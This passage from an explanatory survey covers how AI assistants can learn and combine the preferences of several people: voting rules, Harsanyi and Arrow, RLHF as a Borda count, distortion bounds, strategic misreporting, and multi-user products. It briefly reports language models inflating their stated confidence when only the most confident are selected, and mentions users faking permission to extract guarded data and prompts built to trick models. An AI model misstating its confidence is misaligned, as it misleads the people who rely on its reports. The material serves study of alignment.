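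The assistant also needed to be uncertain about why she took the train. Suppose it had given a 10% chance to the possibility that the booking tool hid flights:

| Trips by train | Confidence that Ruth prefers trains, assuming she could have flown | Confidence, allowing a 10% chance of hidden flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 58% |
| 20 | over 99.999% | 50% |

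In the last column, more data eventually corrects the error. Under the noisy choice model, even someone who prefers trains should occasionally fly, so a long unbroken run of train journeys is evidence that the tool is hiding flights. After ten trips, the assistant is 84% sure that it is. The assistant still can't tell what Ruth prefers, but it has good reason to ask her.

This works only because somebody thought of hidden flights. The assistant can't learn a preference that is missing from the possibilities it considers, even if it stays uncertain among the others. Suppose Ruth likes trains for short journeys and flights for long ones, but the assistant considers only "prefers trains" and "prefers flights". After eight short journeys by train and three long ones by plane, it will again be 99.3% sure that she prefers trains, and it may book her a ten-hour rail journey.

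An assistant needs information beyond a person's behaviour to find the missing explanation, which it could get by asking Ruth a question or looking at the booking tool. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simple explanations isn't enough to infer from behaviour both what someone wants and how they choose. An assistant can also assign some probability to all its explanations being wrong, and stop to ask when none of them fits a person's choices well. This won't catch every error, because a wrong explanation can fit quite well, as one does for the five train journeys. A system can also learn a preference that nobody holds when people misstate theirs on purpose or when it pools the ratings of people who disagree.

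An assistant's uncertainty about what people want helps least when their preferences change. Even if an assistant could predict perfectly how Alice's tastes will develop, it might not know whether to order the fast food, because it would still have to decide whether to follow her current preferences or her later ones.

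## How can conflicting preferences in a team be combined?

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to choose one of three project plans, P, Q or R. By asking them questions, their shared assistant has learned how much each person values each plan on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Chloe | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The assistant still doesn't know which plan the team should adopt. Five well-known rules lead to three different answers, with the winner in bold:

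| Rule | How it scores a plan | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority comparison | Number of other plans it beats in a two-way vote | **2** | 0 | 1 |
| Borda count | 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place | **4** | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | Everyone's utilities added together | 15 | 15 | **18** |
| Product, or Nash welfare | Everyone's utilities multiplied together | 49 | **125** | 120 |
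| Maximin | Utility of the worst-off person | 1 | **5** | 2 |

Majority comparison and the Borda count use only rankings. P wins because Ana and Ben both rank it first, and it would still win even if it were a disaster for Chloe.

Under the sum rule, a large gain for one person can outweigh smaller losses for others. Moving from P to R lowers Ana's utility by 1 and Ben's by 5 but raises Chloe's by 9. The product rule favours balance, because doubling a person's utility has the same effect on the product whether they start at 2 or 5. Maximin goes further and ranks plans only by the utility of the worst-off person. It would rank Q above a plan worth 10 to Ana, 10 to Ben and 4.9 to Chloe, though few teams would want to make that choice.

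### What is one point worth?

The last three rules treat a point for Ana as comparable with a point for Chloe. But the zero and unit of Chloe's scale are arbitrary, so the assistant could rescale her numbers without changing any choice she would make, even between gambles.

| Change to Chloe's numbers | Sum | Product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | R | Q | Q |
| Halved | P | Q | Q |
| Divided by five | P | Q | R |
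| 5 added to each | R | P | P |

The product doesn't depend on the unit of anyone's scale, which is an advantage, but it does depend on where zero is. The sum depends on the unit but not on where zero is, and maximin depends on both.

One common fix is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst plan scores 0 and their best scores 1. P then wins under the sum rule with a total of 2, compared with 1.5 for R and about 1.04 for Q. But this treats Ana, whose utilities range only from 5 to 7, as if she cared as much as Chloe. It also makes the product rule useless here, because every plan is somebody's worst and so scores zero.

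The team could instead tie the numbers to something outside the three plans. For the product, a natural zero is the outcome each person would get if the team failed to agree. For the sum, the assistant could ask how many hours of extra work each person would accept to get their favourite plan. This still assumes that an hour of extra work is an equal burden for everyone, but at least the team can see that assumption and argue about it.

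### Harsanyi's case for adding

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave a famous argument for a weighted sum. It rests on three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory.
- The group's preferences between gambles do too.
- If everyone prefers one gamble to another, so does the group.

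It follows that the group's utility function must have this form, where each w is a weight:

Group utility = w(Ana) × Ana's utility + w(Ben) × Ben's utility + w(Chloe) × Chloe's utility

The assumption about the group excludes the product rule. If the team tossed a coin between P and R, the expected utilities would be 6.5 for Ana, 4.5 for Ben and 5.5 for Chloe. Their product is about 161, which ranks the coin toss above both P (49) and R (120). Under expected utility theory, a gamble can't be better than every outcome it might produce. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes the underlying principle, independence, under which adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others doesn't change which of them is better. A team might reasonably reject independence for groups, since a coin toss gives both sides a fair chance, unlike choosing either plan outright.

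A team that accepts all three assumptions still has to choose the weights. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* points out that equal weights need a further assumption. R wins with equal weights, but P wins if Chloe has half the weight of the others. Q can win only if Ben's weight is more than seven times Ana's, so a team that likes Q as a fair compromise probably doesn't accept Harsanyi's assumptions.

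The theorem's relevance to ethics is also disputed. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount Amartya Sen's criticism that it had hardly any. One reason for doubt is that the theorem's utilities describe people's choices between gambles and may not measure how well off people are. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the theorem to justify training language models on the sum of users' utilities, but notes that the paper's own utilities describe definite outcomes, not gambles.

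### Arrow's limit on rankings

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he asked what a group could do with rankings alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for a rule that turns people's rankings into a group ranking:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
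- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a "dictator", a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. The problem can arise with just three colleagues and three plans. Suppose Ben changes his mind and ranks Q first, then P, then R. Now Ana and Ben prefer P to R, Ana and Chloe prefer R to Q, and Ben and Chloe prefer Q to P. Majority comparison produces a cycle, so whichever plan the team picks, two of its three members prefer the same other plan.

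The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it violates the fourth condition. This matters when an assistant writes the options itself. Suppose it adds two slightly worse copies of R to the original list, and everyone ranks them just below R. With five plans, first place is worth 4 points and last place 0. P now gets 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 points and R gets 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, so R wins even though nobody's opinion of P or R has changed.

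| Rule | Why Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out |
|---|---|
| Majority comparison | It can produce a cycle |
| Borda count | Other options can affect how it ranks two plans |
| One person always decides | That person is a dictator in Arrow's sense |
| Sum, product, maximin | They use utilities as well as rankings |

Despite the theorem, majority comparison can still work for some team decisions. With the original rankings, it gives a clear order of P, R, Q. In some kinds of decision, cycles are impossible. For example, if the plans differ only in length, and each person likes a plan less the further it is from their ideal length, a majority of the three will favour the middle of their three ideal lengths over any other length.

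### Leaders, areas and stakes

Most teams decide without calculating anything, often by leaving the choice to a leader. This is quick and makes clear who is responsible. If the leader follows their own ranking, Ana or Ben would pick P and Chloe would pick R. A leader who listens to the others may pick Q instead. The assistant can apply this rule only if it knows who has authority over which decisions.

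Some teams require everyone to agree. In this example, members disagree about every pair of plans, so this rule never selects a plan. The project then stalls, or the team keeps its existing plan, which favours anyone who was already happy with it.

Another common rule is that each person decides in their own area. This works well when people care mostly about their own part of the work. When they also care about each other's, the rule can lead to a result that everyone likes less than another option, as Sen showed in 1970. Suppose the team could try a new charting tool in Ben's section, in Chloe's section or in neither. Ben distrusts the tool and would prefer that nobody use it, but he would rather use it carefully himself than leave it to Chloe. Chloe is keen on the tool and would most like Ben to try it, but she would rather use it herself than drop it. Ben decides not to use it in his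 section and Chloe decides to use it in hers, although both would have preferred Ben to use it instead. They could make a deal that Ben will use it, but an assistant that strictly enforces the boundaries would prevent this.

A team can also give more weight to people with more at stake. If Ben will do most of the work and his utilities count double, the totals are 22 for P and 20 each for Q and R. Harsanyi's theorem allows this, but the weighting can count Ben's stake twice, because his utilities may already reflect how much work he will do. Similarly, Chloe's utilities may have a wide range because she has a lot to gain or lose. Basing weights on something the team can check, such as hours of work, is safer because people who report their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate.

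### When a reward model pools the team's choices

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the pooled reward model in standard RLHF acts as a voting rule called Borda count. An option's Borda count here is its average chance of winning a comparison with another option, which ranks options in the same order as the points system.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until no small change would predict the comparisons better. At that point, each option's predicted average win rate equals its observed one:

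Observed win rate of x = average over options z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of x − score of z)))

The right-hand side always rises with the score of x, so the option with the highest win rate must have the highest score.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compare every pair of plans and always choose the one they prefer. P wins 67% of its comparisons, R wins 50% and Q wins 33%. The fitted scores are about 0.47 for P, 0 for R and −0.47 for Q. Chloe's 10 for R affects these scores only by putting R at the top of her list.

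A strong need can disappear in the same way. Suppose Chloe is blind and needs written descriptions of the charts in a report, while Ana and Ben find the descriptions a little distracting.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With descriptions | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Without descriptions | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 67% |

The reward model will learn that "people" prefer reports without descriptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention these grants less, which greatly harms the few who need them.

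Nobody could detect the problem from the pooled comparisons, because they would look the same if Chloe only mildly liked descriptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data. They also show that Borda count gives the right ranking when, roughly, people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every option. Giving more weight to intense preferences isn't always safe either, since some people want extreme things.

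The match with Borda count is exact only with unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each option. Real reward models score new answers using what they learned from others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when everybody prefers the second. They also note that adding near-copies of an option can change the Borda result, as with the copies of R. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone must then decide what counts as close.

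### How much can pooling cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio called distortion:

Distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves, in the worst case

If a method picks P for Ana, Ben and Chloe, the ratio is 18/15 = 1.2. The method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible groups of users. Distortion assumes that the goal is to maximize the sum of utilities, so it isn't useful to a team that prefers Q for its fairness.

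The model puts everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assumes that everyone makes noisy choices with the same β, where a higher β means more reliable choices. The noise helps because people make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes give information about how strongly they feel. Suppose the team compares only P and R, with its utilities divided by 10. At β = 1, R wins 52% of the comparisons, which agrees with the sum of the utilities. At β = 5, P wins 52%.

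Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose 20% of users value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At β = 5, A beats any other option about half the time (0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.50). The other options also beat each other half the time, so the data can't distinguish A from them, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and each of the others' is 0.08.

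Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the reward model and looks for a way of answering that no alternative would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. This method does not involve multiplying utilities. If the team's members always choose the plan they prefer, it picks P, which beats both alternatives. In the cycle created when Ben changed his mind, it picks each plan a third of the time.

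With many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below the following value when each person makes one comparison, and Nash learning achieves it:

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

When nothing ties the trained model to its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this value.

| β | Nash learning | RLHF, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
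| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, RLHF's distortion is also at least about β, roughly twice that of Nash learning. But Gölz and colleagues prove that when training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while the limit on Nash learning's distortion stays the same.

In one example, people compare three answers, A, B and C. Most people love C and slightly like A, while a tiny minority loves only B. Nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are against C, and B wins slightly more of these than A does because of the minority, so B gets a higher score than A. The model almost never produced C to begin with, and the penalty for departing from its original behavior stops it from learning to. That leaves A and B, and the model produces B because it has the higher score, even though almost nobody wants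 it.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) replied that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Their results don't contradict each other, because the exponential loss occurs only when the comparisons cover very different answers from those the model initially produces. The 2026 paper measures this mismatch with a number B, which is about 3 if no answer is more than 20 times as common in one set as in the other. It also analyses a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the reward scores can be.

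| | Gölz and colleagues | Oko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between comparisons and the model's own answers | Can be extreme | At most B |
| Limits on reward scores | None | Yes |
| Distortion of RLHF with a drift penalty | Can grow exponentially with β | Roughly proportional to β × B in a typical case |
| Distortion when the two sets match | Left open, but at least about β for large β | Proportional to β, the best possible apart from a constant factor |

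*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually fail just because users disagree. That seems right for average utility when developers collect fresh comparisons of their model's own answers. The conclusion is less reassuring when they reuse comparisons of another model's answers. Chloe could also fare badly even if average utility is high. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that even Nash learning's guarantee covers only the whole population, not the groups within it.

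With a team of three, the assistant can avoid the worst of this because it knows who made each choice and can ask more than once. With enough comparisons, it could estimate how much more each person values one option than another. But comparing these estimates between people requires assuming that they all have the same β, since careless answers look like mild preferences.

### Remedies, and which ones suit a joint decision

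Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, without telling the model which standard each rater used. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The drop shows that the model had detected the conflict between the two sets of ratings.

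A system can then cautiously judge each answer by the low end of its range. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful replies. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25.1% of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13.4% of the time. The cautious version was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

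For a joint decision, this method is mainly useful for warning the team about disagreements. It could show that people disagree about chart descriptions, but it wouldn't show who needs them or how badly.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply maximin to training:

1. The program sorts people into groups and fits a reward model to each group's comparisons. It then moves each person to the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeats until the groups settle.
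2. It finds the group that is worst off with the language model's current answers.
3. It trains the language model to do better for that group, then checks again which group is worst off.

In a test with two groups of simulated users, a single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were equal in size. When the other group was ten times larger, its accuracy fell to 42.0%. The researchers also measured how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original model, when judging by each group's preferences:

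| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups equal in size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, group A ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the top row. The test used only 50 prompts, so the 8-point lead for group B is a difference of about four prompts. In another experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and MaxMin-RLHF satisfied both. But a review can be both positive and short, while no plan gives Ana, Ben and Chloe everything they want. *MPO* (2025) adds that the method takes a lot of computation and can be unstable in training.

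Unlike a range of scores, MaxMin-RLHF produces a joint decision. With the utilities in the original table, its rule picks Q. But comparisons determine only the differences between a group's scores, so the zero on each scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to all of Chloe's numbers made P the maximin choice, and shifting one reward model's scores relative to another's could change the choice in the same way. The team would need to agree on a common zero before it could identify who is worst off.

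Developers can also fit a separate model to each person. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that do this from a handful of comparisons by treating each person as a mixture of tastes that many people share. This is the best solution when each person can receive a different version. For example, Chloe can receive a report with chart descriptions while Ana and Ben receive one without, so nobody has to compromise.

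The team can't carry out P for Ana and R for Chloe, though. Separate models supply the utilities in the table at the start of this example, but the team still needs a rule for turning them into a joint decision. If similar decisions come up often, taking turns or drawing lots may be fairer than applying the same formula each time. For a single important decision, the team should ideally choose its rule before anyone knows which plan will win. The assistant can calculate the result under several rules and tell the team when the results differ, as they do here. It can also ask Chloe why she dislikes P so much, since the discussion may lead to a fourth plan that all three prefer to Q.

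## Can team members gain by misstating what they want?

If the assistant adds up the utilities of Ana, Ben and Chloe, it picks R, which has a total of 18 but is worth only 2 to Ben. Suppose Ben expects this and says that P is worth 10 to him and the other two plans are worth nothing.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben (false report) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | **18** | 10 | 16 |

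P now wins, and it is really worth 7 to Ben. Chloe can't make R win again by exaggerating too, because even if she rates P at 0, it still beats R by 17 to 16.

In an assistance game with one person, misleading the assistant only hurts that person, because both have the same goal. Here the assistant maximises the team's total while Ben cares about his own utility, so he can gain by misleading it. If all three members give 10 to their favourite and 0 to the rest, P gets 20 points and R gets 10. The sum rule then just counts first choices, and the scores no longer show how strongly anyone feels. The assistant may also wrongly record that Ben sees no difference between Q and R.

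The other rules that use utilities have the same weakness, and sometimes a small lie is enough:

| Rule | Honest winner | False report | New winner | Value to the person who lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | R | Ben rates P at 10 and the rest at 0 | P | Rises from 2 to 7 |
| Product | Q | Chloe rates Q at 4 instead of 5 | R | Rises from 5 to 10 |
| Maximin | Q | Chloe rates Q at 1 instead of 5 | R | Rises from 5 to 10 |

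People can still gain by misstating what they want when they vote instead of giving numbers. Suppose Ben now likes Q best, each person votes for one plan, and ties go to the plan that comes first in the alphabet. If Chloe votes for R, her first choice, the vote is tied and P, her last choice, wins. If she votes for Q, it wins by two votes to one. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, introduces strategic voting with an election of this form. Standard RLHF has a similar problem because it ranks options as a Borda count does, and An and Du note that annotators who understand this can have a reason to misreport.

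### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that such rules are very limited. Their theorem covers rules that turn people's rankings into a single winner without using chance. If people can have any ranking of the options, every such rule has at least one of these features:

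- One person is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
- No more than two options can ever win.
- In some situations, somebody can gain by misreporting.

Gibbard (1973) derived this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* from a more general theorem about games, which also applies to numerical ratings. The theorem doesn't imply that lying always helps. With the team's original rankings, nobody can gain by misreporting under the Borda count, because P gets 4 points from Ana and Ben alone and Chloe can't raise either of the other plans above 3.

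The team could get round the theorem by drawing one of the three ballots at random and adopting that person's favourite, a method known as random dictatorship. Each member then does best by voting honestly, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. P would win two thirds of the time and R one third, for an average total utility of 16 instead of 18. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, also describes drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them. He calls both methods unattractive, but proves that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a mixture of rules in which either only one person's ballot counts or only two options can win.

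Some rules also remove the incentive to misreport when people's preferences have a simple structure. Suppose Ana wants a 2-page report, Ben wants 5 pages and Chloe wants 9, and each prefers lengths closer to their ideal. If the assistant averages their requests, Chloe can ask for 20 pages and get exactly 9. If it takes the median, it picks 5 pages whether she asks for 9 or 20, and asking for fewer than 5 would only give her a shorter report. But a team can't make its members' preferences fit this pattern, and Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting ballots that don't fit would just force people to misreport.

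Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. Suppose each person's utility for a plan is the number of extra hours they would work to get it. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for the loss that their report causes the others, here by working extra hours for another department. Without Chloe, Ana and Ben would choose P, which is worth 14 to them, but with her they get R, which is worth 8. Chloe therefore works 6 extra hours and is still better off than with P. Ben works no extra hours if he is honest. If he lies to get P, the value to Ana and Chloe falls from 16 to 8, so he works 8 extra hours for a plan worth 7 to him. This works only if everyone's utilities share a unit that people can pay in, and few colleagues would want to work the extra hours.

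### Learning from several people at work

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to several people with different reward functions. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their rewards, while each person tries to maximise their own.

People can mislead a robot with their actions as well as their words. In one simulation, two people each showed a robot a route across a grid, and the robot inferred a single reward function from both routes. The second person did best by taking the route she really preferred when their tastes overlapped, but did better with a different route when their tastes conflicted. A simple program could find such routes, so people can't rely on effective misleading routes being hard to find.

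The paper then analyses a "bandit apprentice" game, in which learning has immediate consequences:

1. Each person knows how much every option is worth to them, but the robot doesn't.
2. The robot lets people take turns choosing an option and carries out their choices. It sees what they chose but not how much they valued it.
3. After a set number of turns, the robot chooses for itself, aiming for the highest average reward.

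Even honest choices can leave the robot without the information it needs. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it.

The game gives people a reason not to lie, because their own choices affect them too. Suppose P, Q and R are ways of running a weekly meeting. Each colleague runs it their own way for several weeks, and the assistant then counts each person's most frequent choice as a vote. As in the earlier vote, Chloe can get Q instead of P by pretending to prefer Q, which is worth 4 more to her per week. But she loses 5 for each week that she runs the meeting as Q instead of R. If the assistant is choosing for only one week, she loses more by lying than she gains.

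If its choice will last for ten weeks, the lie is worth 40, so it pays as long as she can manage it in fewer than eight false weeks. She has to fake at least half of her turns to change her vote, so with 16 or more turns she does better to be honest. Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version for a final choice that lasts one turn. Honesty is everyone's best policy, whatever the others do, when:

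Turns per person > 2 × C / ε

C is an upper limit on the value of anyone's favourite option, and ε is a lower limit on the gap between a person's favourite and their next choice. To change their vote, a person has to pretend on at least half the turns, and they lose at least ε each time, while the final choice can't be worth more than C. The protection is therefore weak for someone who barely prefers R to Q, because they lose almost nothing by pretending. It is also weak when the final decision matters much more than the earlier turns, as it often will at work.

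In a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculate how much a personal stake discourages lying in a vote with three people and three options. Without one, a third of all possible preferences give a person a reason to lie in some situation. If people care as much about the direct result of their own choice as about the robot's decision, the share falls to a ninth.

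Both papers also propose a method of sharing control that reveals people's whole rankings. Each round, the robot lets each person choose one option, but carries it out only if that person hasn't chosen it before. People who prefer to have good things sooner will therefore choose options in order of preference. An option earns 1 point when somebody chooses it in the first round, 1/2 in the second and 1/3 in the third. There is a 50% chance overall that the robot stops early and picks an option completely at random. Otherwise, it picks an option with probability proportional to its points.

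For Ana, Ben and Chloe, this gives P a 38% chance, R 33% and Q 29%. The average total is 16. The method's distortion, or worst-case loss of welfare, grows roughly with the square root of the number of options. This guarantee is respectable for a method that learns only rankings, but few teams would let an assistant choose a project plan this way.

### Strategyproof learning from feedback

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who give false comparisons to influence a trained model. The paper assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and level of detail, and that choices follow the noisy choice model. Under these assumptions, a single dishonest person can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. People can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which trains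 for the worst-off group.

Preventing members from gaining by misstating what they want can lower the team's welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or a third for a team of three. That worst case is extreme. It requires either that one member decides for everyone and has interests that conflict with the others', or that only two options can win and both are nearly worthless to everyone. In the three-plan example, picking one member's ballot at random achieves 16 out of 18, or 89%.

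Their own method doesn't use payments, which they think are often impractical. It estimates each person's weights, with margins of error, from their comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. The most anyone can gain by lying roughly halves when each person makes four times as many comparisons.

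This guarantee holds only if the system can adjust each feature without changing the others. A client report doesn't meet this condition, because adding a full methods section also makes it longer. The welfare guarantee also depends on having many people. With only three people, the median can be far from the average, however much data each person provides.

A median rule can overlook one person's strong need. Chloe needs written descriptions of charts, which are worth −1 to Ana, −1 to Ben and +10 to her. The sum is +8, but the median is −1, so a median rule would leave the descriptions out. The median doesn't depend on how far Chloe's value is above the others, so a true 10 has no more effect than an exaggerated one.

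*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine preferences once people have reported them. It assumes that utilities are weighted sums of fixed features and that the designer knows what kinds of choices the model will face. It shows that a strategyproof method is equivalent to offering each person a menu that depends only on what the others report and giving them their favourite item from it, so nobody can improve their own menu by lying.

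The paper's main example is random dictatorship, with each person's chance of being picked fixed in advance. The system can pick a new person for each question and answer as that person would. A single trained model can match or closely approximate the average results. Under the paper's assumptions, voting on each question without considering how strongly people feel is also strategyproof.

Random dictatorship again does worst when a few people have a strong need and the majority weakly prefers not to meet it. Chloe would get her descriptions a third of the time, for an average total of 14.7. Always including them would give 20, and even a coin toss would give 16. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how bad this can get. But on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, the method lost only a limited share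 of the best possible welfare. People in the kidney and food data disagreed more about how much things mattered than about which direction was better.

The paper also proves that standard RLHF is strategyproof if people label without random errors, and if the model later faces the same mix of two-way choices and answers them with the probabilities it learned. A false label can then only hurt the person who gives it. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the conditions don't hold for a team choosing the highest-scoring of three plans. There, a false comparison of two plans can change how both rank against the third.

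### Does it matter among colleagues?

People who work together know a lot about each other's preferences, which makes a profitable lie easier both to find and to spot. Ana may know that Ben was happy with Q last week, so his rating of 0 will look odd if she can see it. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, a 2026 paper on public programmes, notes that misrepresentation often occurs where oversight is weak. An assistant that collects ratings privately removes some of the oversight that colleagues would otherwise provide.

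Working together repeatedly gives people another reason to be honest. Suppose the team faces many decisions like this one, and the three people take turns being in Chloe's position. Over three decisions, each person gets 6 + 2 + 10 = 18 if everyone is honest, and 7 + 7 + 1 = 15 if everyone exaggerates. Ben gains 5 by lying today. If that ends honest reporting for good, he loses an average of 1 in every later decision, so he is worse off overall if more than five decisions remain. But if Chloe always has the strong preference, Ana and Ben do better when everyone exaggerates, so repetition won't keep them honest.

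Concern for reputation can also discourage people from misstating what they want. In 2016, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to make racist comments within a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the sender. That seems right for racist comments, but a team member who rates a plan 0 instead of 5 risks much less.

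None of these papers tested how often colleagues exaggerate to a shared assistant, so the size of the problem in real teams is unknown. *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (2018) paid people according to the rankings they gave a matching algorithm, but each participant sought a place for themselves among simulated rivals. That is a poor model of colleagues who have to agree on one plan and carry it out together.

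The evidence about AI agents is more direct, and it matters if team members let agents speak for them. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked language models how confident they were in their answers. The models raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.218 when only the most confident would be selected, although their evidence hadn't changed. Rewarding accuracy as well reduced the increase to 0.070. That remedy requires finding out later whether an answer was correct, but no later event will show whether P was really worth 10 to Ben.

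A shared assistant can still make lying less useful. It can take the median answer on questions such as page length, and let people take turns deciding small matters that come up often. For larger decisions, it can give more weight to what people actually give up to get a plan, such as by taking on extra work. It can also ask Ben whether Q would be as bad for him as R. He could lie again, but his colleagues could check that specific comparison against what he has said before.

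## How well do assistants serve several people at once?

An assistant has to keep track of what Ana and Ben each want before it can weigh their preferences against each other. It also needs to know who has authority on each subject and what information it may share with each person. Companies already sell assistants whose work depends on these skills.

### What teams are using

Claude Tag, the shared assistant that Anthropic launched in June 2026, is still in public beta. Everyone in a Slack channel shares one Claude, so one person can pick up a task where another left it. Administrators choose which tools and data Claude can use in each channel. They also limit its memory, so a Claude that works with the sales team won't pass what it remembers to the engineers. They can see a log of everything Claude has done and who asked for it. According to Anthropic's documentation, anyone in the Slack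 workspace can give Claude work in a channel by default, and Claude can use a person's own connections to other services for that person's requests.

These settings control what Claude can access, but they don't determine what it should do when Ruth asks for two pages and Deniz asks for ten, because both have permission to ask.

AI companies' general rules for their models go a little further. Anthropic's constitution, its January 2026 statement of how Claude should behave, allows the business that deploys Claude to tell it how to prioritise different users. One person might have authority over a project's design and another over its budget, as in any large organisation, but this works only if somebody has assigned the roles. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, ranks OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. In its 2025 versions, a later instruction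 generally replaces an earlier one from the same level. That suits one person who changes their mind, but if a team's messages all arrive at the same level, it favours whoever wrote last.

Other products give each person their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions the delivery company DoorDash, where several people's agents can add items to one group order, and OpenAI's dots, which give each person an agent in a space they share with teammates.

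The models behind all these products learned mostly from conversations that each had only one user, and Yang and colleagues point out that training goals reinforce this focus on a single user. A model first learns to produce a single best reply to a whole conversation, and RLHF then gives that reply a single score, regardless of who is taking part.

### Following a team's rules

Yang and colleagues built a test called Muses-Bench to measure how models cope with several principals. It treats the assistant's task as a weighted sum with limits:

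Maximise Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(action), over the actions that the rules allow

Uᵢ is person i's utility, and wᵢ is a weight that somebody outside the model has set. The rules exclude any action that satisfies a lower-ranking person's request over a conflicting one from someone who ranks higher. They also exclude revealing private information to anyone without permission to see it. Both exclusions apply no matter how much utility the action would produce.

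The benchmark has three scenarios, each of which fixes the weights and rules in advance:

- **Instructions.** People of different rank send requests together. For example, a chief executive halts a project while an engineer asks for blog posts about its progress. The model has to choose which requests to follow and then carry them out, including details such as a word limit.
- **Access.** The model guards information such as a salary database. Some users have permission to see it, and others may pretend to have permission or put pressure on the model over several rounds.
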